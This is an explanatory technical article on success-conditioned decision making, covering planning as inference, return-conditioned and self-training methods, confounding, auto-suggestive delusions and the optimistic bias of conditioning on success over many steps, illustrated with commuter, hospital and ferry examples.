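# Choosing actions by assuming success: why it is sound for one decision and optimistic over many steps

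## What does it mean to choose an action by assuming success?

Choosing an action by assuming success is a way to make decisions under uncertainty. An agent (a person, robot or computer program) supposes that it has reached its goal, works out which action it would probably have taken in that case, and takes that action. Researchers in planning, robotics, cognitive science and language-model training all use versions of this method, often under different names.

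A commuter has noted, for 100 mornings, how she travelled to work and whether she arrived by nine. She took the bus on 60 mornings and was on time on 30 of them. She cycled on the other 40 and was also on time on 30. To choose for tomorrow, she looks only at the 60 mornings when she was on time. She took the bus on half of those and cycled on the other half, so she tosses a coin. Assuming success has raised her chance of cycling, the more reliable option, from 40% to 50%.

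### The recipe and its vocabulary

The general method starts with a model, which assigns a probability to every combination of actions and outcomes the agent might meet. It also needs a success event, the outcome the agent assumes has happened, which here is arriving by nine. Before the assumption, each action has a prior probability, which is 0.6 for the bus and 0.4 for the bicycle. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, with the success event as the evidence. The result is the posterior, the probability of each action given success, which for the commuter is 0.5 each. The agent draws its action from the posterior or, in some versions, takes the action with the highest posterior probability.

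Assuming success means treating it as evidence, even though it lies in the future and nobody has observed it. Toussaint (2009), in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, describes goals as "mental observations" of future events. In the paper's example, someone walks past an advertisement for ice cream and imagines eating one later. Inference then fills in the steps between now and then, including the next movement.

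Most goals lie several steps away, so the recipe needs some vocabulary for sequences. Suppose that the commuter's bus runs only as far as an interchange, where she either takes a tram or walks the rest. On a good day she gets there at 8:40, on a bad day at 8:55, when the last useful tram has gone. Her full record looks like this:

| Route | Mornings | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 40 | 30 |
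| Bus, interchange at 8:40, tram | 20 | 16 |
| Bus, interchange at 8:40, walk | 20 | 12 |
| Bus, interchange at 8:55, tram | 10 | 0 |
| Bus, interchange at 8:55, walk | 10 | 2 |

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, such as being at the interchange at 8:40. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as taking the tram. *Transition probabilities* are the true probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. If her record reflects the true odds, taking the bus from home gets her to the interchange at 8:40 with probability 2/3, because that happened on 40 of 60 bus mornings. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as home, bus, interchange at 8:40, tram, office on time. The *starting policy* is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses actions before assuming success. Under hers, she takes the bus from home with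 probability 60%, and at the interchange she is equally likely to take the tram or walk.

V(s) is the probability of eventual success from state s under the starting policy, so V(home) is 60/100, or 0.6. Q(s,a) is the probability of eventual success after taking action a in state s and then following the starting policy. From home, it is 0.5 for the bus and 0.75 for the bicycle. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the *advantage* of the action, here −0.1 for the bus and +0.15 for the bicycle. The bus's 0.5 averages over mornings when she went on to make good choices at the interchange and mornings when she did not.

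The *success-conditioned policy* picks action a in state s with probability P(a | s, success), calculated for an agent that follows the starting policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes this as learning "to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". At home, the commuter picks either option with equal probability. At the interchange at 8:40, she takes the tram with probability 16/28, about 0.57. At 8:55 she always walks, because no tram she took at that time got her there in time.

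### Planning as inference, and two newer uses

The oldest line of work is called planning as inference. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, describe an agent that assumes its actions will bring reward and then looks for the actions that make this assumption most plausible. They trace the beginnings of the idea to the 1980s.

Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to solve decision problems with software that could only calculate probabilities. He turned each decision into a chance variable with an arbitrary prior, and the value of each outcome into the probability of a yes-or-no event. In his worked example, the values run from −3 to 7, so adding 3 and dividing by 10 rescales them to between 0 and 1. The better of two actions then has a success probability of 0.51, which converts back to an expected value of 2.1. This conversion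 lets the method of assuming success handle goals that can be met to different degrees.

Cooper still calculated forwards, from each action to its chance of success. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, calculated backwards, from success to the action. Their example is whether to take an umbrella after hearing a weather forecast. They gave all the options equal prior probability, treated the best possible outcome as if it had been observed, and picked the option that this made most probable. They proved that for one decision this method selects the option with the highest expected utility. For a series of decisions, they settled the last one first and worked backwards, so that each earlier choice took account of the best later ones.

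*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes their posterior given that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps. According to Toussaint, Raiko and Tornio independently developed the same idea, which they called "optimistic inference control". In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that the most probable action sequence in Attias's method does not maximize expected reward. They instead repeated the inference, building each round's policy from the previous round's posterior, and proved that the likelihood this procedure maximizes is proportional to expected future reward.

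In psychology, Solway and Botvinick (2012) proposed in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* that the brain plans this way, taking reward "as a premise" and inferring the course of action that best explains it. Botvinick and Toussaint acknowledged that year that most of the work on this proposal was still theoretical, but they cited working applications in robotics, such as finding a posture from which a robot can grasp a partly hidden object.

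Many machine-learning researchers now learn the version in a tutorial by Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine attaches a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to every time step and sets the probability of a yes to the exponential of the reward at that step. Conditioning on a yes at every step weights each trajectory by its natural probability times the exponential of its total reward. Much the same construction underlies current work on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that derives both perception and action from probabilistic inference. For example, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) and *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) both describe desired futures with a "preference prior" and relate it to exponentiated reward.

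Return-conditioned models apply this method to recorded behaviour. The return is the total reward collected along a trajectory. The model learns to predict the next action from the state and the return that followed, and its user then specifies a high return. Russo credits the approach to Schmidhuber's 2019 work and to the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, classifies these models as offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Karwowski (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, studies retraining them on their own actions.

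Developers of language models use the recipe when they fine-tune a model on its own successful outputs. They sample many answers, keep those that pass some check, and train the model to imitate them. An early example is STaR, a 2022 method in which Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own written reasoning wherever that reasoning had led to a correct answer. Russo describes the practice as a core part of the training that follows a model's initial training, and lists DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, among the large systems that rely on it. In this setting, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The transition appends that token to the text, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choices.

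### A rule, a plan and a forecast

The posterior gives probabilities for whole trajectories, including every later action and chance event, not only for the next action. People have used it in three different ways without always saying which one they meant. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) complain in *What type of inference is planning?* that the literature on planning as inference shows "no consistency" about the kind of inference involved.

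An agent that uses the posterior as a *rule* takes only the next action from it. The agent then observes the new state and conditions on success again from there. This is the success-conditioned policy, and it lets the commuter walk when the bus has arrived late.

Used as a *plan*, the posterior gives the entire action sequence at the outset. Suppose the commuter's bicycle is being repaired, so only her bus mornings are relevant. She arrived by nine on 30 of them, 16 by tram and 14 on foot, so the most probable plan given success is "bus, then tram". If she follows that plan, on one morning in three she will be waiting at 8:55 for a tram that cannot get her there by nine. She will succeed 53% of the time, compared with 60% if she takes the tram when it is 8:40 and walks when it is 8:55.

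Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call the missing quality reactivity. They show that the best fixed plan does as well as the best policy when the result of every action is certain, but can do worse when results are random. On 5,000 small artificial problems, their approximate method for finding reactive policies beat exact calculation of the best fixed plan when randomness was high, but did worse when randomness was low. They also built a problem in which the agent could pay to reduce how much it needed to react to its surroundings. The reactive method did not pay and earned a reward of 1. A strong planner of the fixed-sequence type paid and earned 0.33, although it could replan at every step.

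If the commuter used the posterior as a *forecast* of what will happen, she would be badly wrong. Of her 30 on-time bus mornings, 28 went through the interchange at 8:40, so the bus runs well 93% of the time given success, but the true figure is 67%. Russo warns against confusing the states that appear in successful trajectories with the states that an agent will visit when it follows the success-conditioned policy. Successful trajectories result partly from good actions and partly from luck, and an agent that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck". The two sets of states are the same in deterministic settings such as text generation, which is one reason the confusion is easy to miss.

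### Success assumed and return maximized

Rawat defines the standard task in sequential decisions, which engineers call control, as finding the policy with the highest expected return. This average counts good and bad luck at their true odds instead of assuming success. If being on time is worth 1 and being late 0, expected return is the probability of being on time, and the commuter maximizes it by cycling every day, which gets her there on time 75% of the time. Under the success-conditioned policy, she still takes the bus half the time, because that policy reweights her old habits and does not search for the best alternative.

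The recipe's failure to reach the best policy is an understandable limitation, but the beliefs that come with it are puzzling. The same application of Bayes' rule that moved the commuter from the bus towards the bicycle, with good reason, also made the bus look far more punctual than it is. It also changed what she should expect herself to do, since she takes the 8:40 tram more often on successful mornings than her habits would predict. Shachter and Peot could prove that the choice comes out right for a single decision. With many steps ahead, it is not obvious whether an agent can follow the calculation's advice about its next action and ignore its optimistic forecast, or whether the forecast has already influenced the advice.

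## Why is the rule sound when there is only one decision?

When only one decision lies ahead, the agent can choose its action by conditioning on success and ignore the optimistic forecast that the calculation also produces. Conditioning multiplies the prior probability of each action by that action's true success rate, which averages over good and bad luck at their real odds. The agent then succeeds at least as often as before, provided that the success event matches what the agent wants and that the agent's past choices did not depend on hidden information that also affects success.

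### From prior to posterior

Consider a single choice among several actions, after which chance decides between success and failure. The agent picks action a with probability prior(a), and the action then succeeds with probability P(success | a). With no later decisions to make, this is the same quantity as Q(s,a). There are two ways to write the probability that the agent picks a and succeeds:

prior(a) × P(success | a) = P(success) × P(a | success)

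Dividing both sides by P(success) gives the success-conditioned policy:

P(a | success) = prior(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

P(success) is the agent's overall success rate, the average of P(success | a) over all actions, weighted by their priors. It is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. If one action succeeds twice as often as another, conditioning on success doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's.

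Chance events affect the result only through P(success | a), which averages over them. If w stands for anything that might happen after the agent takes action a, then

P(success | a) = Σ P(w | a) × P(success | a, w)

where the sum runs over every possible w. Each event has the weight P(w | a), its real probability after action a, and not the probability it has once the agent assumes success.

In Cooper's worked example, an agent must choose between two actions without knowing whether a certain condition holds, and the evidence makes the condition about 62% likely. On the rescaled values, the first action succeeds with probability 0.7 if the condition holds and 0.2 if it does not. The second action never succeeds if the condition holds and always succeeds if it does not. Averaged over both possibilities, the first action succeeds with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.38.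 With an even prior over the two actions, an agent that assumes success takes the first with probability 57%. An agent that pictured only the best possible outcome would take the second, because only that action can make success certain.

The rule is sound for one decision in the sense that it raises or lowers each action's probability according to that action's true success rate. A lucky outcome counts in an action's favor only in proportion to how likely it is.

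### How much the success rate rises

Write p for the success rate of an action and E[p] for the average of p under the prior, which is the agent's old success rate. An agent that draws its action from the posterior has a new success rate of

Σ P(a | success) × p(a) = Σ prior(a) × p(a)² / P(success) = E[p²] / E[p]

The variance of p, a measure of how widely the actions' success rates are spread, is E[p²] − E[p]². The new success rate is therefore

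E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

or the old mean plus the variance divided by the mean. A variance is never negative, so the success rate never falls. It stays the same only if all the actions that the agent ever takes succeed equally often.

The commuter's choice at home counts as a single decision if she keeps her old habits at the interchange. Her success rates of 0.5 by bus and 0.75 by bicycle have a variance of 0.015, so conditioning on success raises her overall rate from 0.6 to 0.625, an increase of 0.015/0.6.

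The gain as a fraction of the old success rate is Var(p)/E[p]², or about 4% for the commuter. Russo calls this quantity "action-influence", since it measures how much the agent's varying choices affect its chance of success. He also proved that it equals the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much they differ. This divergence is the average of (new probability/old probability − 1)² over actions drawn from the old policy. Someone who knows both policies can therefore calculate the relative improvement without running any new trials.

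Versions of this guarantee predate the current methods. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analysed a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 for static problems, where actions have no later consequences. They identified circumstances in which the procedure is certain to raise the average return, even when it changes the policy's parameters by large amounts.

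The guarantee compares the new policy with the one that produced the record, which is not always the one the agent would otherwise use. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that pursue several goals, pool all their experience, and then condition on each goal separately. Suppose an agent pursues goals A and B equally often. One action reaches A 60% of the time and B the other 40%, and a second action has the reverse odds. If the agent already picks the better action for its current goal 90% of the time, it reaches that goal 58% of the time. But both actions are equally common in the pooled record, so after conditioning on A, the agent picks the better action only 60% of the time and reaches A 52% of the time. This is better than the pooled record's 50% but worse than the original 58%. In the paper's own example, which also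 has one state and two goals, returns fell by about 13%. The paper proves that the problem does not arise when the agent has only one fixed goal.

### A better policy, but not the best one

A rule that never makes the agent worse may still improve it very little. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a standard model of a single choice between two options, called arms. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the agent starts by pulling each half the time. Success is almost equally good evidence for either arm, so conditioning on it changes the probabilities of pulling them only to 0.495 for the worse arm and 0.505 for the better one. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the improvement the agent would get by always pulling the better arm.

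A strong prior can hold an agent back even when the arms are very different. Suppose that one arm succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent pulls the better arm on only 10% of occasions. Its overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Half of its successes come from each arm, so the posterior is 50/50. Following the posterior raises the success rate to 0.5, but always pulling the better arm would raise it to 0.9. An agent that compared the two success rates directly would switch completely to the better arm. But the posterior is the probability that the agent was pulling a given arm when it succeeded, so it depends on how often the agent pulled each arm as well as how often each arm succeeds.

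With a strong prior, it also matters how the agent uses the posterior. Shachter and Peot's proof for picking the most probable action depends on their even prior, which makes the posterior proportional to the success rate. Suppose the agent initially pulls the good arm only 5% of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.14. The posterior for the good arm is then 32%. If the agent draws its action from the posterior, its success rate rises to 0.36. If it always takes the most probable action, it pulls the bad arm every time and its success rate falls to 0.10. The guarantee that performance never falls therefore applies to drawing from the posterior, and to taking the most probable action only when the prior is even or close to it.

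Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of an action by P(success | a)/P(success), which is at most 1/P(success). An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore at most double the probability of any action. An action that the agent has never tried stays at probability zero, however good it might be. No method could determine such an action's value from the record alone. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows this with two environments that produce identical records, even though an untried action always succeeds in one and always fails in the other.

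Russo showed that, for a single decision, no policy has a higher success rate than the rule's while staying equally close to the starting policy, as measured by chi-squared divergence. This measure heavily penalizes any large increase in the probability of a rare action. The rule therefore finds the best policy for an agent that stays near its past behaviour, and the spread of its past results determines how far it moves. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) shows that after k rounds of conditioning, each on fresh results, an action's weight is its prior probability times the kth power of its success rate, so the agent converges on the best action it had any chance of trying. In the example with the 10% prior, a second round would put 90% on the good arm, but Russo's nearly equal arms would need about 230 rounds to reach 99%.

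### Success must be the real aim

The gain formula concerns the probability of the success event, so it helps the agent only if the agent wants to raise that probability. This is simple when the aim is yes-or-no, such as arriving by nine. For aims that come in degrees, Russo describes a counterpart to Cooper's rescaling that works on recorded data. It rescales each result to between 0 and 1, then labels it a success with that probability, so a result of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The average success rate then equals the average rescaled result, so raising the success rate also raises the average result.

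This link no longer holds when the agent assumes a particular high result. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a guaranteed return of 10 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 100. An agent that assumes it has received 100 will always gamble, although the gamble is worth only 1 on average. With Russo's labels, the guaranteed 10 would count as a success ten times as often as the gamble.

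### Past choices must not depend on hidden information

The derivation treats P(success | a) as the success rate the agent will have if it chooses a. A record of past behaviour gives the success rate on the occasions when someone did choose a. The two rates can differ if whoever made those choices knew something that isn't in the record.

A hypothetical hospital has 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease. Mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe cases 30%. The doctors give a drug that does nothing to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones.

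| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 20 | 78 of 100 |
| Untreated | 20 | 80 | 42 of 100 |

If the record contains only treatments and outcomes, the drug looks very effective, because 78% of treated patients recovered and only 42% of the others did. Of the 120 patients who recovered, 78 took the drug, so a program that conditions on recovery will treat 65% of future patients instead of 50%. According to the gain formula, the recovery rate should then rise from 60% to about 65%, but it will stay at 60% because the drug has no effect.

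The error occurs because assuming recovery makes the program treat the patient as probably a mild case. Mild cases make up 50% of all patients but 75% of those who recovered. The program then copies what doctors do with mild cases, which is to prescribe the drug.

In this example the mistake only wastes medicine, but the same reasoning can also lower the success rate. Suppose the drug reduces every patient's chance of recovery by 5 percentage points. In the record, 73% of treated patients would still recover, compared with 42% of untreated patients. Conditioning on recovery would raise the share of patients treated from 50% to about 63%, and the recovery rate would fall from 57.5% to 56.8%. The rule's guarantee fails because the success rates in the record do not reflect the true effects of the actions.

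Statisticians call a hidden factor like severity a confounder, because it influences both the action and the outcome. If the record included severity, the program would compare mild cases only with other mild cases, find that 90% of them recover with or without the useless drug, and leave the treatment rate unchanged. The commuter's record could have the same fault. If she tends to cycle on dry mornings, and dry weather also makes the buses punctual, her figures make cycling look better than it is.

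### Observing an action and choosing it

Researchers who study causation distinguish between observing an action and intervening to bring it about. They write P(success | a) for the probability of success given that someone was seen taking action a, and P(success | do(a)) for the probability if the agent sets the action regardless of hidden factors. Seeing a doctor prescribe the drug is evidence that the patient has a mild case, but deciding to prescribe it provides no such evidence, because the decision cannot change how ill the patient already is.

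For the useless drug, P(recovery | treated) is 0.78. The rule requires P(recovery | do(treat)) instead. We calculate this by weighting the recovery rates for mild and severe cases by each group's share of all patients, rather than its share of those the doctors chose to treat. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

More data of the same kind does not help. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* describes a demonstrator who sees a fair coin toss and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, the action decides the outcome, and action 1 always succeeds. In the other, the coin alone decides the outcome, and heads always succeeds. In both environments, anyone watching the demonstrator sees action 1 succeed every time and action 0 fail every time. But an agent that takes action 1 without seeing the coin will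 succeed every time in the first environment and only half the time in the second. This record contains many examples of both actions, unlike the example of the untried action.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) draws the same conclusion for one-step decisions in general, that the effect of choosing an action usually cannot be recovered from confounded records without further causal assumptions or extra information. Rawat adds that a standard correction, which reweights logged outcomes by how often the old policy took each action, is also biased. The correction needs the probability of the action given the hidden factor, which the log does not contain.

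Copying experts does not protect against this problem. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from drone footage of a motorway. Human drivers react to the tail light of the car in front, which is not visible from above, so the program could perfectly imitate an ideal driver using everything in the footage and still drive badly. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the version closest to assuming success, in which an agent learns from demonstrations that reached a goal, but the demonstrator may have had information that the agent lacks.

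### Auto-suggestive delusions

Sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it, can make the same mistake about their own actions. This can happen when a model learns from the behaviour of people who had information it lacks. When it later acts in their place, it treats its own action as evidence of what such a person would have known. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors "auto-suggestive delusions".

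Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and the results correctly learns that every box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random. If it picks box 1, it applies what it learned about the expert, infers that the prize is in box 1, and predicts success with certainty, although its real chance is one half.

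Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that only what is found inside a box, not the choice of box, counts as evidence about the boxes. This requires knowing what causes what. For example, if someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the choice was made, opening box 1 really would guarantee a prize.

The delusion does more harm when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five arms, the best of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data knew the best arm and pulled it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The researchers showed three runs of 20 pulls for each of two ways the model could treat its past actions. When the model treated its own pulls as the expert's, it settled on the best arm in one run and spent most of the other two on a wrong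 one. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

The model gets stuck if it treats its own pulls as the expert's. The expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm when it is the best one as when it is not, so the model's pull multiplies that arm's odds of being best, against any other arm, by six. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only three. The odds therefore double after the model pulls the arm and gets nothing.

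Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to planning by assuming success. The agent chooses which goal to assume, so the assumption is one of its own actions and is not evidence about the world. If the agent conditions on the goal as if it were an observation, it can draw false conclusions about any hidden factor that affects the result, as the hospital's program did about severity.

The size of the delusion depends on where the agent's information comes from. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts a large delusion when the expert's actions reveal most about the hidden factor, for instance when the expert acts with complete consistency but results are noisy. The delusion should be small when most of the evidence comes from how the world responds. Ortega and colleagues similarly expect it to be negligible in the many settings where observations reveal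 enough about the situation.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a language model that has to name the author of a research paper. It lacks the information and guesses "Maxwell", which becomes part of the text. In the human writing the model was trained on, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues accordingly.

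Douglas and colleagues also produced the delusion in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Part of the code changed from game to game, and only the experts knew it. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished setting the switches, so it predicted success after setting them itself, and was often wrong. The researchers then had the model play, labelled the games it lost as failures, and trained it further on these games. Their measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it won rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice could not reveal the part of the code that only the experts knew.

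Training a model on its own attempts removes the hidden cause, so the condition also holds when developers fine-tune a language model on its own successful answers. The model chose each token from the preceding text alone, and the record contains all of that text. The condition isn't guaranteed when a model imitates successful human writing, because people who write for the web know things that never appear on the page.

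## What does assuming success do to beliefs about chance?

When an action can lead to several situations, assuming success makes the favourable ones look more likely than they are, through the same formula that raises the probability of good actions. An agent can carry out its revised action probabilities because it chooses its own actions, but expecting a good outcome does not make it more likely. The agent still uses the true odds of each chance event to choose its next action, but it uses the revised odds to forecast what will follow.

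### Separating actions from chance

Suppose that an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s'. Under the starting policy, this step has probability prior(a | s) × P(s' | s,a). Here prior(a | s) is the agent's usual probability of choosing a in that state, and P(s' | s,a) is the transition probability. Once the agent assumes success, Bayes' rule multiplies the step's probability by V(s')/V(s), the ratio of the chance of success after the step to the chance before it:

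P(a, s' | s, success) = prior(a | s) × P(s' | s,a) × V(s') / V(s)

*Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) derives the same expression for an agent that leaves a region of states at one particular exit. Multiplying and dividing by Q(s,a) splits it into an action factor and a chance factor:

Action factor: P(a | s, success) = prior(a | s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

Chance factor: P(s' | s,a, success) = P(s' | s,a) × V(s') / Q(s,a)

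The action factor is the success-conditioned policy. It is the rule for a single decision, with Q(s,a) as the success rate, and it still averages over chance at the true odds:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s' | s,a) × V(s')

where the sum runs over every possible next state.

The chance factor multiplies the true probability of each next state by the chance of success from that state, divided by the chance of success just before the agent found out where it would land. The results are the *success-conditioned transition probabilities*. If success is twice as likely from a state as it was just before the agent found out, that state becomes twice as probable.

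The commuter's record shows both factors at work. One of her routes was to take the bus, reach the interchange at 8:40, take the tram and arrive by nine:

| Step | Decided by | Probability before assuming success | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bus | her | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Reaches the interchange at 8:40 | chance | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Takes the tram | her | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Arrives by nine | chance | 0.80 | 1.00 |
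| Whole trajectory | both | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The last figure matches her record, in which 16 of the 60 on-time mornings followed this route. Along a whole trajectory, nearly all the V and Q terms cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Only 1/V(home) remains, which is 1/0.6. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every successful trajectory by this number and sets the probability of every other trajectory to zero. This is equivalent to deleting the late mornings from her record, whether bad luck or bad choices made her late.

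### The Doob h-transform

Mathematicians call the reweighting of chance events a Doob h-transform, after Joseph Doob. *Doob's Lagrangian* (2024) traces it to his 1957 work. The function h gives the probability of the assumed event from each state, so here h is V. According to *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), Doob originally studied a random process that must leave a region through a given part of its boundary.

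Suppose a gambler with no decisions to make bets £1 at a time on a fair coin until he has either £10 or nothing. With £x in hand, his chance of reaching £10 first is x/10. If we assume that he does reach £10, the probability that he wins the next toss is ½ × (x + 1)/x. This is 60% when he has £5, 75% when he has £2 and 100% when he has £1, because losing his last pound would end the game. Assuming success therefore raises the apparent chance of winning a toss most when he is closest to losing everything.

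Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, review the proof that a process with these altered probabilities generates the same trajectories, in the same proportions, as running the original process many times and discarding the failures. This is useful in physics, where the event of interest may be too rare to wait for. They describe the alteration as the smallest extra "force" on the process that guarantees the event. Someone who writes a simulation can apply this force by loading the simulated coin, but the gambler at the table has no way to apply it.

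### A real gain and an illusory one

The action and chance factors have the same algebraic form. Each multiplies the probability of an option by the success rate that follows it, then divides by the average. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over actions, and Q(s,a) is the average of V(s') over next states. The gain formula for a single decision therefore applies to both:

Reweighting actions: E[Q] becomes E[Q²] / E[Q]

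Reweighting chance: E[V] becomes E[V²] / E[V]

For actions, the average is over the choices available in state s, weighted by the starting policy. If the agent draws its next action from the posterior and then follows the starting policy, it succeeds at the higher rate. For chance, the average is over the states that might follow a given action. The agent would predict the higher rate if it treated the reweighted odds as real for that one step. But the real odds have not changed, so an agent that takes the action and then follows the starting policy still succeeds with probability E[V].

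The algebra does not distinguish the probabilities the agent can set from those it cannot. Levine says the resulting agent believes it may control the dynamics of its environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty that grows as it departs from the true odds. He calls this degree of control "unrealistic in most control problems". Karwowski likewise says the picture of the environment is over-optimistic because conditioning changes the transition probabilities along with the actions.

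In some models the agent does have this control. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* begins with environments such as mazes, where each action leads to exactly one next state. The agent can therefore set the probabilities of its next states directly, with a penalty for departing from a default pattern. Reweighting next states here amounts to choosing actions, so the agent can actually achieve the gain.

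### The ferry and the road

A traveller wants to reach a town across a bay before evening. He can drive round by road, which gets him there in time half the time, or go to the dock and hope for a ferry. The ferry runs on only 20% of days. If it runs, he arrives in time with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, he has to improvise, and his chance falls to 0.1. So far he has chosen the ferry and the road equally often. In 1,000 typical trips, his results would be:

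| | Trips | In time |
|---|---|---|
| Dock, ferry running | 100 | 90 |
| Dock, no ferry | 400 | 40 |
| Road | 500 | 250 |

Choosing the ferry succeeds on 130 of 500 trips, or 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). This is the correct weight for the decision because it counts the days with no ferry at their true frequency. The traveller chose the ferry on 130 of his 380 successful trips, so assuming success rightly lowers the probability of choosing the ferry from 50% to 34% and raises that of the road to 66%.

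But the ferry was running on 90 of the 130 successful trips that began at the dock. Given that he chooses the ferry and succeeds, the probability that it runs is 69%, although the true probability is 20%. The calculation that correctly made him warier of the ferry also made it look more than three times as reliable as it is.

The gain formulas give the size of each effect. Reweighting his actions raises his actual success rate from 38% to about 41.8% if he follows the new policy, though always taking the road would raise it to 50%. Reweighting the ferry's chance of running raises the forecast for a trip by ferry from 26% to 65%, but those trips succeed no more often than before. The full posterior also conditions whatever happens after he boards or starts to improvise. It contains only successful trajectories, so it forecasts success with certainty.

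If the traveller used the 69% forecast as the chance that the ferry runs when making his decision, he would rate the ferry at 65% and the road at 50%, and would wrongly head for the dock. He would have counted the assumed success twice, once as evidence that the ferry runs and again when comparing the ferry with the road.

The same distortion affects facts that are already fixed but unknown to the agent. Suppose the harbour master decided last night whether the ferry would run today. Before the traveller has chosen a route, assuming success raises his probability that the harbour master decided to run it from 20% to 37%, because he succeeds on 70% of days when the ferry runs and on 30% of days when it does not. Levine's version of the factorization includes this adjustment as a change to the probabilities of the starting state. The traveller's 34% and 66% remain correct because his past choices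 did not depend on the harbour master's decision. The hospital's program adjusted its beliefs about severity in the same way, but its decision went wrong because the doctors' past choices depended on severity.

### How the gap grows with length

Suppose that a plan works only if ten independent events all go well, each with probability 0.9. The plan works 35% of the time, but in the posterior, which assumes success, every event is certain to go well. The probability of each event rises only from 90% to 100%, yet together these changes make a plan that usually fails look certain to succeed. With fifty such events, the plan would work about 0.5% of the time, and its posterior probability of success would still be 100%.

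Conditioning again after each event does not help. After nine events have gone well, the forecast for the tenth is still 100%, although that event fails one time in ten. The forecast stays at 100% until something essential goes wrong. Then V is zero and the formula is undefined, because it divides by zero. Brun and Sun treat such states as the end of the run, so the method learns nothing about how to act in them.

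Even in a long plan, assuming success can change the probabilities of individual events only slightly. If the plan needs only eight of its ten events to go well, it works 93% of the time, and assuming success raises the probability that each event goes well from 90% to about 92%. The chance factor for an event is V(s')/Q(s,a), so it stays close to 1 when success is nearly as likely whichever way the event turns out. The distortion is largest for events that are unlikely to go well and that success depends on heavily, such as the ferry running.

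### Where successful runs go, and where the agent will go

As the commuter's forecast showed, successful runs owe something to luck that an agent cannot copy. Russo gives the exact size of the effect: successful runs visit a state V(s)/P(success) times as often as runs under the starting policy do, where P(success) is the overall success rate. For the traveller, the shares of trips are:

| Situation | Starting policy | Successful runs only | Success-conditioned policy |
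|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, ferry running | 10.0% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| Dock, no ferry | 40.0% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| Road | 50.0% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

The traveller finds the ferry running more than twice as often on successful trips as on trips in general. Under the success-conditioned policy, he finds it running less often than before, because he goes to the dock less often and the ferry is no more likely to run when he does. He takes the road equally often on successful trips and under the success-conditioned policy, because reaching the road depends only on his choice.

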